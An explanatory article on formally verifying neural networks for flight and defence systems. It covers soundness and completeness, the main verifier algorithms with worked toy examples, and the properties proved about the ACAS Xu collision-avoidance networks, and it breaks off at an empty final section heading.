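# Formal verification of neural networks in military and avionics systems

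## What it means to prove something about a neural network

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that software or hardware meets a precisely stated requirement. Computer scientists have worked on such proofs for ordinary programs since the 1960s, but proofs about neural networks are much newer. Part of the interest in them comes from aviation, where engineers want to use trained networks for tasks in which a wrong answer can kill people. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) lists possible uses that include collision avoidance, taxiing, vision-based landing, runway debris detection and the inner control loops of flight-control software.

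A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network meets a given requirement for every input in a stated set. If the network does not meet it, the verifier should produce an input for which the network violates the requirement. The verifier may also stop without an answer.

### Networks and properties

A feedforward network is a mathematical function: numbers go in, and other numbers come out. Between the two lie layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number that arrives from the previous layer by a fixed weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. In most of the networks that researchers have verified, this function is the ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into zero: ReLU(x) = max(0,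 x). With the weights of a layer in a matrix W and its biases in a vector b, the rule for the whole layer is

output of the layer = ReLU(W · input of the layer + b)

The last layer usually has no ReLU. A training algorithm adjusts the weights and biases over many examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones. For the networks considered here, developers then freeze these values, so the function stays the same in operation.

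A statement about a neural network needs to specify the inputs for which it is meant to hold. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced one of the best-known early verifiers, uses a toy network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output. The first hidden neuron computes ReLU(x), the second computes ReLU(−x), and the output is their sum. An input of 0.5 gives 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, and an input of −0.5 gives 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, so the network outputs the absolute value of its input. (The paper describes the output as always identical to the input, but its equations give that result only for inputs of zero or more, the range its example uses.) Someone who tested only the inputs 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 could conclude that the network always returns its input unchanged, which is true for every input from 0 to 1 but false for every negative input.

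A property does this. It consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition that the outputs must then meet. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write it as

x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y

where f is the network, X the set of inputs in question and Y the set of acceptable outputs. A counterexample is an input inside X whose output lies outside Y. One is enough to refute the property. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) has about the smallest case possible: take f(x) = x, and require that for every x within 0.1 of 1 the output be at least 1. The input 0.99 is a counterexample.

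The prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, are an example from aviation. Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to another aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can hold its course, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. A sensible requirement is that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close, ahead and approaching.

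Katz and colleagues had to define each term of this property in numbers before a verifier could check it. "Close" became a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet. "Ahead" became a direction within 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees, of the aircraft's heading. "Approaching" became a difference in heading of at least 3.10 radians, which is nearly head-on, with the aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. The output condition is that the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest of the five. A proof would cover only inputs within these bounds. An intruder at 1,400 feet is outside them, as is one at 1,600 feet that flies at only 900 feet per second, and in those cases the network can give any output without violating the property.

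### Soundness and completeness

Verifiers prove a property of a neural network by looking for a counterexample and showing that there is none. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on a yearly contest that works this way. Each task consists of a network, a time limit and a description of what a counterexample would look like. The property counts as proved if no input can fit the description.

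A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A verifier can have one of these qualities without the other. For example, a program that answered "undecided" to every question would be sound but useless. If it instead tried ten thousand random inputs and reported "proved" when none of them failed, it would be unsound, even if its answers were usually right.

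The reason to build an incomplete verifier is speed. Liu and colleagues explain that many methods compute a set that contains every output the network can produce but may be larger than necessary. If this set fits inside Y, the property holds. If part of it lies outside Y, either the network violates the property or the approximation is too loose. Suppose the toy network's input ranges from −1 to 1. Each hidden neuron then takes values between 0 and 1, so a verifier that looks at the neurons one at a time can guarantee only that their sum lies between 0 and 2. The output actually never exceeds 1, because the two neurons are never positive together. The property "the output is at most 1.5" is therefore true, but a sound verifier using only this calculation could not prove it.

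Soundness matters more for safety than completeness, because a false proof could put a faulty network into the air, whereas an undecided property only delays engineers. The scoring rules that Ladner and colleagues describe reflect this by awarding 10 points for a correct answer and none for an undecided one, and deducting 150 for an incorrect one. The definition of completeness varies somewhat in the literature. For example, *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier complete if it confirms every true property, and does not require it to produce counterexamples to the false ones.

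### Testing and certification

Testing means running the network on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. It shows how the network behaves on those inputs but only suggests how it behaves on others. Testing every combination of 100 evenly spaced values for each of the five inputs in the flight example would take ten billion runs, and neighbouring distance values would still be about three feet apart. The network could still give a wrong answer between the tested points. Katz and colleagues note that earlier work towards certifying collision-avoidance logic included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which they consider insufficient to show that a network has no faulty behaviour. A proof also covers the inputs between test points because it treats the whole set of inputs at once.

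Proofs do not replace tests, because a test can run on the actual flight computer with actual sensors attached, while a proof deals with a mathematical description of the network.

Verification also differs from certification, which is an act of an authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes the aim of certification in aerospace as ensuring that hardware, software and processes follow defined requirements and that the probability of failure is very low. This covers much more than the properties of a network. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, engineers must also examine equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data. A manufacturer can include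 a proof in its submission, and the authority decides how much weight to give it. Researchers often use the word "certificate" for a proof about a single input to an image classifier, but no authority issues such certificates.

### Why flight software is a special case

Aviation has a specific reason to want proofs about neural networks, which comes from how it approves conventional software. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers must link each requirement to the lines of code that implement it and the tests that check it. They must be able to trace these links forward, to show that no requirement was missed, and backward, to show that all the code serves a requirement.

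A trained network breaks these links. In a hand-written collision-avoidance program, a reviewer could point to the line that compares the distance with 1,800 feet, but no line of the network's code corresponds to "close". That code is a short routine of multiplications and additions, much the same whether the network avoids collisions or recognises runway signs. The networks differ in their weights. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to map these automatically tuned values to particular functions. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the problem, likewise concludes that developers can no longer use tracing to show that the implementation is complete.

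The usual measures of test coverage are also less useful for neural networks. They record how much of the code's structure the tests have exercised. In conventional software, an unexercised branch can point to a missing test or a function nobody requested, but a network has hardly any such branches. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a finding that one randomly picked input was enough to reach 100% code coverage, a figure that is formally correct but carries almost no information.

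Formal verification partly avoids this problem. A proof ties a requirement directly to the behaviour of the whole network, without anyone having to find the weights responsible. Verification helps less with tracing backward from the network to its requirements, because proving ten properties leaves open any behaviour they don't cover, including functions that nobody intended.

With weapons, there may also be no time for a person to intervene. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, discussed proposed systems in which computers would make launch decisions within seconds. If no one can overrule the machine, assurance that it will behave correctly has to exist before it goes into service. Smith argued that proofs of correctness could not provide that assurance. He was writing about conventional programs, but his main reasons also apply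 to neural networks.

### Four conditions for a useful proof

A proof about a network supports a conclusion about a real aircraft or weapon only if four separate conditions all hold.

First, the property must express what matters. The property in the flight example rules out only the answer "clear of conflict", so a network that advised a turn towards the intruder would satisfy it. The property also concerns one evaluation of the network, while a collision results from many evaluations and from how the two aircraft move between them. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to verify that following the network's advice avoids collisions. Experience with conventional software suggests that this condition deserves more attention than it tends to get. Nancy Leveson, in a column on software safety quoted by the blogger egdaylight, held that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from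 unsafe requirements". If she is right, there is a realistic danger of correctly proving that a network meets an unsafe requirement.

The second condition is that the verifier is right and that it finishes. Verifiers are programs, with bugs and rounding errors. Katz and colleagues used fast but inexact floating-point arithmetic and acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee soundness. Such mistakes are hard to catch because, while anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, a report of "proved" can't be checked that way. *SoundnessBench* (2024), which presents test cases for verifiers, points out that when one verifier reports success and no other can refute it, there is no ready way to test whether the first is sound. Katz and colleagues also showed that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so the running time of every known method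 explodes in the worst case, and a verifier may need more time than any project has.

Third, the verified network must be the one installed. Verifiers generally work on a translated copy of the network, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, and the aircraft may run yet another version. *TorchLean* (2026) warns that developers can prove a property of one object while the deployed system executes another. Even when the copy is faithful, the proof usually assumes exact real numbers, while the onboard computer rounds. Szász and colleagues show that a correct proof about the exact network need not hold for the deployed one.

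The last condition is that the assumptions about sensors and surroundings hold. The flight property takes its five input numbers as given, so it does not cover a radar that misjudges the distance, or a second intruder. Better verifiers will not change this, because proving a theorem about the real world means proving it about a mathematical model of the world, as Paulson (2025) observes in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. Smith gives the example of the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, which on October 5, 1960, indicated a large contingent of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officials who assessed the threat doubted it, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and no counterattack followed. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals back to earth. A proof that the program met its specification would not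 have prevented the alarm, because the designers had not thought of the moon.

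## How a verifier decides whether a property holds

The toy network of Katz and colleagues adds the outputs of its two hidden neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). If it subtracts the second instead, the network becomes

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

and returns its input unchanged for every x. A positive input passes through the first neuron. A negative one passes through the second, which reverses its sign, and the subtraction reverses it back. Suppose engineers want a proof that for inputs between −1 and 1 the output never exceeds the input by more than 0.1:

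−1 ≤ x ≤ 1 ⇒ y − x ≤ 0.1

The property holds because y − x is always zero. A verifier has to prove it from the weights alone, and the example is small enough to work through by hand with each method.

### Two cases for every ReLU

A ReLU neuron is active when it passes its incoming number on and inactive when it outputs zero. Once a verifier fixes which neurons are active, the whole network becomes a linear function. The verifier can then search for a counterexample by linear programming, which means looking for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. Standard methods do this quickly even with thousands of variables.

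A network can have too many combinations of neuron states to check one by one. Each neuron has two states, so n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. That is four for the toy network and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for one of the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. Many combinations never occur, however. In the toy network, the two neurons can be in the same state only at x = 0, so two cases cover the whole range. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) notes that for many practical problems, far fewer than 2ⁿ combinations occur.

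The NP-completeness proof by Katz and colleagues concerns the search for a counterexample to a property with linear conditions. One half of the proof is easy: running the network on a proposed counterexample checks it quickly, which places the problem in the class called NP. The other half shows that the problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a logic puzzle. The puzzle gives a list of clauses of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a variable or its negation, and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. To turn a puzzle into a network, Katz and colleagues use an input of 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not A" becomes 1 − A, and a clause becomes

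1 − ReLU(1 − (A + B + C))

which equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the clauses, and the output condition demands that the sum equal their number. Any input that meets this condition solves the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on all networks would also be a fast solver for all such puzzles. The translation must also rule out inputs between 0 and 1. (The expression that Katz and colleagues print for this purpose rules out nothing, because it stays within its permitted range for every input from 0 to 1. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0 for each input x does work, so the theorem stands.)

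No known method solves any NP-complete problem in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. But the theorem concerns the worst case over all networks and properties. A given collision-avoidance network may still be easy to verify, and a sound verifier that sometimes returns no answer could still be fast. Some network designs are also easier to verify than the general case. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* shows that for shallow networks, and for "two-level lattice" networks, which compute maxima of minima of linear functions, verification time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons if the rest of the problem, including the number of inputs, stays fixed. The result is therefore of little use for networks that take images, which have many inputs.

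### Intervals, triangles and a split

Interval arithmetic bounds a network's output with the least computation, little more than running the network twice. It computes a lowest and highest value for each neuron from those of the layer before. Each hidden neuron again outputs a value between 0 and 1, so the upper bound on y − x is 1 − 0 + 1 = 2. This bound is correct but far too loose to prove the property, because it assumes x = 1 in the first neuron and x = −1 in the last term at the same time.

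A better bound keeps x as a variable and replaces each ReLU with a region that is easier to handle. Suppose the number z that enters a neuron lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Then

ReLU(z) ≥ 0

ReLU(z) ≥ z

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

These three lines enclose a triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU, so the method is called the triangle relaxation. In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so the third line is (z + 1)/2. A linear-programming solver can now find the largest y − x that the triangles allow, which is 0.5, at x = 0. At that point, the triangle allows an output of 0.5 for the first neuron, although its real output is 0. The new bound is a quarter of the interval bound, but it still exceeds 0.1, so the property remains undecided.

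The verifier needs a triangle only for neurons whose input can have either sign, so it can avoid triangles by splitting the problem at x = 0. For x between 0 and 1, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0, so y − x = x − 0 − x = 0. For x between −1 and 0, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so y − x = 0 − (−x) − x = 0. The upper limit of y − x is 0 in both cases, which proves the property.

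Interval and triangle relaxations alone are sound but incomplete. Splitting makes the verifier complete, because once it has split on every undecided neuron, only exact linear problems remain. Avoiding that many splits is difficult, and the main families of verifiers use different methods to do it.

### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex ("ReLU with simplex") builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. These values satisfy all the equations, but some values may lie outside their permitted limits. The algorithm repeatedly picks a variable that is outside its limits and adjusts others to bring it back. If no adjustment can bring it back, the problem has no solution.

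Katz and colleagues extended this tolerance for temporary errors to the ReLUs. They represent each hidden neuron by two variables, its values before and after the ReLU. The program lets these values temporarily violate the ReLU function, then repairs the pair by changing one of them. It splits on a neuron, trying the active and inactive cases in turn, only if the same pair needs repeated repairs (five in their implementation).

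In the worked example, the program would look for an x between −1 and 1 with y − x ≥ 0.1. If there is none, the property holds. In one possible run, all variables start at 0, so y − x is too low. The program raises the first neuron's output to 0.1, but this doesn't match the neuron's input, x, which is still 0. The program repairs the mismatch by raising x to 0.1, which brings y − x back to 0. The next round raises both values to 0.2, and y − x again returns to 0. After five repairs, the program splits the problem into two cases. If the first neuron is active, y − x equals minus the second neuron's output, so it can't be positive. If the first neuron is inactive, x is at most 0, which makes the second neuron active, and y − x is 0. Neither case reaches 0.1, so there is no counterexample.

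If a solution exists, the program may find it through repairs alone. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the program searches their version of the network for an input between 0 and 1 that gives an output of at least 0.5, and it finds x = 0.5 without any splits.

The program also uses two techniques from conventional solvers. The first is to derive tighter limits for the other variables after each split, which often determines whether further neurons are active or inactive. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the rest. The second technique is conflict analysis. If a contradiction appears after eight nested splits but follows from the fifth, the program can undo splits eight, seven and six at once instead of exploring their alternatives.

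Reluplex is sound and complete as a mathematical procedure, but rounding errors in the actual program weaken the guarantee of soundness. In the worst case it still has to check all 2ⁿ combinations, and a single query on a large network can take millions of simplex steps.

### Star sets

Another family of methods sends the entire input set through the network, layer by layer, and checks whether any of the resulting outputs fall in the forbidden region. ExactReach, one of the algorithms that Liu and colleagues survey, does this with polytopes, which are flat-sided bodies such as cubes and pyramids. A ReLU turns a collection of polytopes into another collection of polytopes, so the calculation can be exact. But if the program stores each polytope as a list of inequalities, multiplying it by a weight matrix takes a lot of computation in high dimensions.

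Star sets avoid this expense. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, define a star as all points of the form

c + t₁v₁ + t₂v₂ + … + tₘvₘ

where c is a fixed centre, the v's are fixed vectors, and a list of linear inequalities limits the coefficients t. Multiplying a star by a weight matrix changes only the centre and the vectors, and cutting it along a plane only adds an inequality to the list. At each neuron the program works out whether the incoming number can have either sign. If it can, the program cuts the star in two at zero and flattens the negative part by setting that coordinate to zero. Both parts then continue through the network.

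The input set of the worked example is a star with centre 0, the single vector 1, and −1 ≤ t ≤ 1, so t equals x. The hidden neurons receive the two numbers t · (1, −1). After the cut at t = 0 and the ReLUs, the part with t ≥ 0 becomes t · (1, 0) and the part with t ≤ 0 becomes t · (0, −1). Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives y = t in both parts, so y − x = t − t = 0.

Because the coefficients still refer to the original input at the end of the calculation, the exact method can also trace violations back to the inputs that cause them. If an output star overlaps the forbidden region, the program can add the forbidden condition to the star's inequalities and apply them to the input star. Tran and colleagues show that this yields every counterexample in the input set, whereas Reluplex stops at the first. The extent of the faulty region matters more than a single point in it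 to a developer deciding whether to retrain a network or restrict its use.

Exact star analysis is sound and complete, but it may produce up to 2ⁿ stars. Tran and colleagues also offer a version that takes less computation because it keeps one star per layer instead of splitting it. This version gives each undecided neuron a new coefficient, constrained by the three inequalities of the triangle relaxation. It is sound but incomplete, and on the worked example it gives a bound of 0.5.

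Bak and colleagues sped up the exact version without changing which cases it covers. One improvement was to follow a single star all the way to the output before turning to the others. On 180 test problems with a ten-minute limit each, this raised the number solved from about 90 to about 120. The gain came mostly from false properties, where the program could stop as soon as one star reached the forbidden region. The order made little difference for true properties, since a proof has to cover every star. They also warn that tools that are complete in theory can run for days on small networks without a result.

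### Mixed-integer encodings

A verifier can also hand the case distinction to a commercial optimiser such as Gurobi. Mixed-integer programming is linear programming in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each undecided neuron, the encoding adds a switch s that must be 0 or 1. If z is again the number before the ReLU, with limits l and u, and r is the number after it, the encoding requires

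r ≥ 0

r ≥ z

r ≤ u · s

r ≤ z − l · (1 − s)

These inequalities force r = z when s = 1 (the active case) and r = 0 when s = 0 (the inactive case). The encoding is therefore exact, and the method is sound and complete if the solver is correct and has enough time.

Solvers typically begin by letting each switch take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating s from the four inequalities shows that this gives exactly the triangle relaxation. In the worked example, the solver would find the same maximum of 0.5 as before, at x = 0 with the first switch at 0.5. It would then set this switch to 0 and then to 1, find a maximum of 0 both times, and stop.

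The solving time depends heavily on the limits l and u. Narrow limits settle many neurons in advance and make the remaining triangles thin. With wide limits, the solver has many switches to try and must solve a new linear program for each attempt. In 2017, Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi eight simple queries on two ACAS Xu networks, with four hours for each. It solved three within about a second and ran out of time on the other five. According to its logs, the slow queries required case distinctions. Verifiers now compute good limits by other means before they call the optimiser. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, uses mixed-integer programming in this way for smaller networks.

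### Bound propagation on graphics processors

For larger networks, α,β-CROWN uses branch and bound but computes the bounds for each case by bound propagation, which is much faster than solving linear programs. Linear-programming solvers give tight bounds but are hard to run in parallel on graphics processors (GPUs). Bound propagation consists mainly of matrix multiplications, which run efficiently on GPUs.

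Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain the basic step. The verifier encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line is the same as in the triangle. The lower line is α · z, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. Starting from the output, the verifier then replaces each ReLU with one of its two lines and works backwards until only the inputs remain. For an upper limit, it uses the upper line wherever a ReLU has a positive coefficient and the lower line wherever the coefficient is negative. In the worked example, ReLU(x) becomes (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) becomes α · (−x), which gives

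y − x ≤ (x + 1)/2 + αx − x = 0.5 + (α − 0.5)x

For x between −1 and 1, the right-hand side is at most 0.5 + |α − 0.5|. A slope of 0.5 gives a limit of 0.5, which matches the linear program. The worst slopes, 0 and 1, give a limit of 1, which is still tighter than the interval bound of 2 because the terms in x partly cancel before the verifier inserts the range of x. The lines depend on l and u for each neuron, which the verifier can compute by treating the neuron as an output and applying the same procedure. According to Li and colleagues, one backward pass takes about as much computation as computing a gradient in training.

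Choosing the slopes is itself a small optimisation problem. *Fast and Complete* (2020) used gradients to tighten such bounds inside branch and bound, a method now known as α-CROWN. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a correct bound, so the program can stop adjusting at any time without risking a false proof. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) showed that with the best settings the result equals that of the linear program, provided both use the same l and u for each neuron. The program can also adjust how it calculates these limits, which can give a tighter bound than the linear program's.

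If the bound doesn't decide the property, the verifier splits on a neuron. This adds a condition to each case, for instance that the number entering the neuron is at least zero. Plain bound propagation can't make full use of such a condition, and the β in the verifier's name stands for the remedy. Suppose a network has two inputs a and b, each between −1 and 1, a split has added the condition a + b ≥ 0, and the verifier needs a lower limit for 2a + b. Without the condition the limit is −3. Now subtract β(a + b), where β is zero or positive. Wherever the condition holds, this can only make the expression smaller, so the minimum of

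2a + b − β(a + b)

over all a and b in the range is still a correct lower limit for the case. With β = 1 the expression reduces to a, and the limit improves to −1, which is the true minimum. A badly chosen β makes the limit looser but never wrong. The verifier therefore tunes β by gradients together with the slopes and doesn't have to solve a linear program for each case. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), this lets a GPU bound thousands of cases at the same time.

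Completeness also depends on β. No input can produce some combinations of active and inactive neurons, and a verifier that can't detect these impossible cases may never resolve them. With β, the bound for an impossible case grows without limit, which shows that the case is impossible. Wang and colleagues proved that their method is sound and complete when it splits on ReLUs and pointed out that the earlier CROWN bounds with the same splitting are not complete.

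Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that computing many quick bounds works better than computing a few slow ones. They compared their method with an older verifier that used the same rule for choosing neurons but solved a linear program for each case. On 100 properties of a small image classifier, the older verifier worked through about 1,000 cases per property in an average of 2,368 seconds, and 36% of the properties hit the one-hour limit. The new method worked through about 510,000 cases per property in an average of 226 seconds, and 6% hit the limit. The older figures came from earlier publications, so different hardware may explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of a difference this large.

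For networks with few inputs, which are common in control, the verifier can split the input range instead of the neurons. Li and colleagues describe two rules, which halve either the longest side of the range or the side to which the bound is most sensitive. Halving works well if the property holds with some margin. For the toy network with inputs from −1 to 2, three halvings are enough to prove y − x ≤ 0.1. The stricter property y − x ≤ 0 is also true, but halving never splits the range exactly at x = 0, and the piece around zero always keeps a small positive bound, so the program would never finish. Splitting on the first neuron proves this property immediately.

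In practice, α,β-CROWN first tries the steps that take the least computation. According to Li and colleagues, it usually starts on control problems by searching for a counterexample, following gradients from many starting points towards a violation. If this fails, it computes bounds once without splitting, which is enough to decide many properties. If the property is still undecided, it begins branch and bound, with further searches for counterexamples in the smaller pieces. If time runs out before every piece is decided, the result is "undecided", as it would be from an incomplete verifier.

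The families have also begun to merge. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, combines bound propagation, star sets, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on GPUs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, is closer in design to Reluplex. It pairs approximate bounds with a logic solver that adds a new rule after each contradiction, so that it doesn't repeat a combination of splits it has already ruled out.

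## What has been proved about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on networks that were developed because the ACAS Xu decision table was too large for the memory of an aircraft computer. Researchers still compare verifiers on these networks nine years later, which probably makes them the best-studied case of proofs about a neural network meant for flight.

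### How the decision table arises

All large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a possible midair collision and advises them to climb or descend. The FAA leads development of a family of successors called ACAS X. ACAS Xa is intended to replace TCAS, ACAS Xu is for larger unmanned aircraft and also advises turns, and ACAS sXu is for small drones. In ACAS Xu, a weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3 degrees per second.

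Irfan, Julian and colleagues, in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, explain that the designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. It consists of states (the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft), actions (the possible advice), the probability of each next state, and costs. The score of an action a in a state s is the total cost to expect after choosing it:

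Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

Here c is the immediate cost, P is the probability that state s′ comes next, and V(s′) is the lowest score available in that state. The sum runs over all possible next states.

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a near collision and 0.01 for an instruction to turn (both numbers are invented). If holding course leads to a near collision with probability 0.03, its score is 0.03. If turning left leads to one with probability 0.005, its score is 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015, so the system advises the turn. If the risk of holding course were only 0.01, holding would have the lower score. The penalties therefore set the balance between preventing collisions and avoiding unnecessary alerts.

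A computer can calculate the scores backwards in time, using a method called dynamic programming. Each state includes τ, the number of seconds until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. The program starts at τ = 0, where the outcome is clear and a horizontal distance below 500 feet counts as a near midair collision. From the scores at that moment, it works back one step at a time. It does this once, before any flight, and stores the results in a table. In flight, the system only has to look up the current state and give the advice with the lowest score.

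The table becomes large because every variable multiplies its size. Irfan and colleagues used an early table for ACAS sXu with 20 distances, 41 directions to the intruder, 41 intruder headings, 6 speeds for the drone, 12 for the intruder, 10 values of τ and 5 possible previous advisories. That makes 121 million states. With five scores per state and four bytes per score, the table takes up about 2.4 billion bytes.

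*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) puts the raw output of the ACAS Xu calculation at hundreds of gigabytes. The designers thinned out the horizontal table by a factor of about 180, but it still exceeds 2 GB, while a current GE Aerospace flight management computer has 512 MB of memory.

### Forty-five networks in place of the table

A neural network can approximate the table in far less space. Researchers first trained a single network on the table's entries and later replaced it with 45 smaller ones, because a small network takes less time to run. Each network covers one combination of previous advice (five possibilities) and τ (nine values between 0 and 100 seconds). It takes the remaining five variables as inputs and has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, with about 13,000 weights and biases. Together, the 45 networks need less than 3 MB.

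The ACAS Xu networks were an early research prototype. The ACAS Xu standard, published in December 2020 as DO-386 in the United States and ED-275 in Europe, describes a different and much larger system. Irfan and colleagues write that the ACAS X systems make their decisions with lookup tables, and networks remain a proposal for compressing those tables. The advice also differs from the prototype's. According to Christensen and colleagues, the system in the standard has the aircraft turn towards a target direction, allows reversals, coordinates with the other aircraft and combines horizontal with vertical advice. A property that requires the answer "strong right" would need rewriting before anyone could check it on that system.

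### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues formulated ten properties and used Reluplex to look for counterexamples to each. The table gives their results and the total run time for the questions Reluplex decided.

| | Requirement | Networks | Result in 2017 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant and much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
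| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder close ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 |
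| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

Some of the input conditions are narrower than they sound in the short descriptions. In property 1, "distant" means at least 55,948 feet, or about ten and a half miles, with the aircraft flying at 1,145 feet per second or more and the intruder at no more than 60. Property 5 covers distances from 250 to 400 feet and directions from 0.2 to 0.4 radians (about 11 to 23 degrees) to the left, and the intruder's heading must be within 0.005 radians (0.3 degrees) of exactly opposite. Property 7, by contrast, covers every distance up to 60,760 feet, every angle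 and every speed in the network's range. Katz and colleagues attribute the time-out on property 7 to this large input set and to the particular network.

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check 171 claims. It proved 130, found counterexamples to 36 and ran out of time on 5. The 166 settled claims took about ten days of computing. Property 1 alone needed 1.5 million case splits, although the maximum nesting depth averaged only 47, far below the 300 possible if every neuron had required a split.

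Katz and colleagues found counterexamples to two properties. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks because the requirement was mistaken, and they then decided that the networks were behaving acceptably. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advice, so after an instruction to turn, "clear of conflict" can have the worst score even when the intruder is miles away. The counterexample to property 8 revealed a mistake in the network, which disagreed with the lookup table on that input. It confirmed a discrepancy that had also appeared in simulations, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to correct it.

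The same properties now serve as a standard test for verifiers. Ladner and colleagues list 186 ACAS Xu tasks for the 2026 competition, and all thirteen competing tools were entered in this benchmark. Each task has a limit of 116 seconds so that the whole set fits into six hours, whereas in 2017 a proof of property 1 took an average of 2.7 hours per network. Relusplitter, another 2026 benchmark, uses existing tasks, including some from ACAS Xu, to create harder ones. The researchers who proposed it consider many established tasks too easy or too hard to tell modern verifiers apart. Repeating the old tasks still has some value, because Reluplex used inexact arithmetic and other programs can now check its answers.

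The competition has 15 more tasks than Katz and colleagues had questions because it applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks, some of which they left out. For properties 3 and 4, they omitted the three networks for an aircraft with no active advice and at least 60 seconds before it loses vertical separation. With that much time, "clear of conflict" may well be the right answer even if the intruder is close ahead. Finding a counterexample on one of these three networks is therefore a fair test of a verifier, but it doesn't show that the network is dangerous.

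### Ten properties are not a specification

The proofs cover only a small part of what the networks can do, so they do not amount to verification of ACAS Xu, or even of the prototype as a whole. Property 7 spans a network's full input range, so the other properties can be measured against it. By volume, the inputs in property 3 make up about one forty-millionth of that range, and those in property 5 about six billionths. Property 6 has the widest input set of any property that Reluplex proved, at about 0.05%. Together, the proved properties cover less than 0.1% of the input range of any network.

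Volume is a crude measure because close encounters matter more than distant ones, but the gaps also include close encounters, such as an intruder 1,000 feet straight ahead, to which none of the proved properties applies. Some of the output conditions are also weak. Property 1 limits a score without determining which advice the aircraft receives.

Engineers could add more properties, but only for situations that they think of. A better option for ACAS Xu is to require that the network always give the same advice as the table. This is a full specification, because the table contains an answer for every state. Whether following that advice keeps two aircraft apart over a whole encounter is a separate question. Few other uses of neural networks have a table like this; for example, nobody has one with the correct answer for every possible camera image.

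### How closely the small-drone networks follow their table

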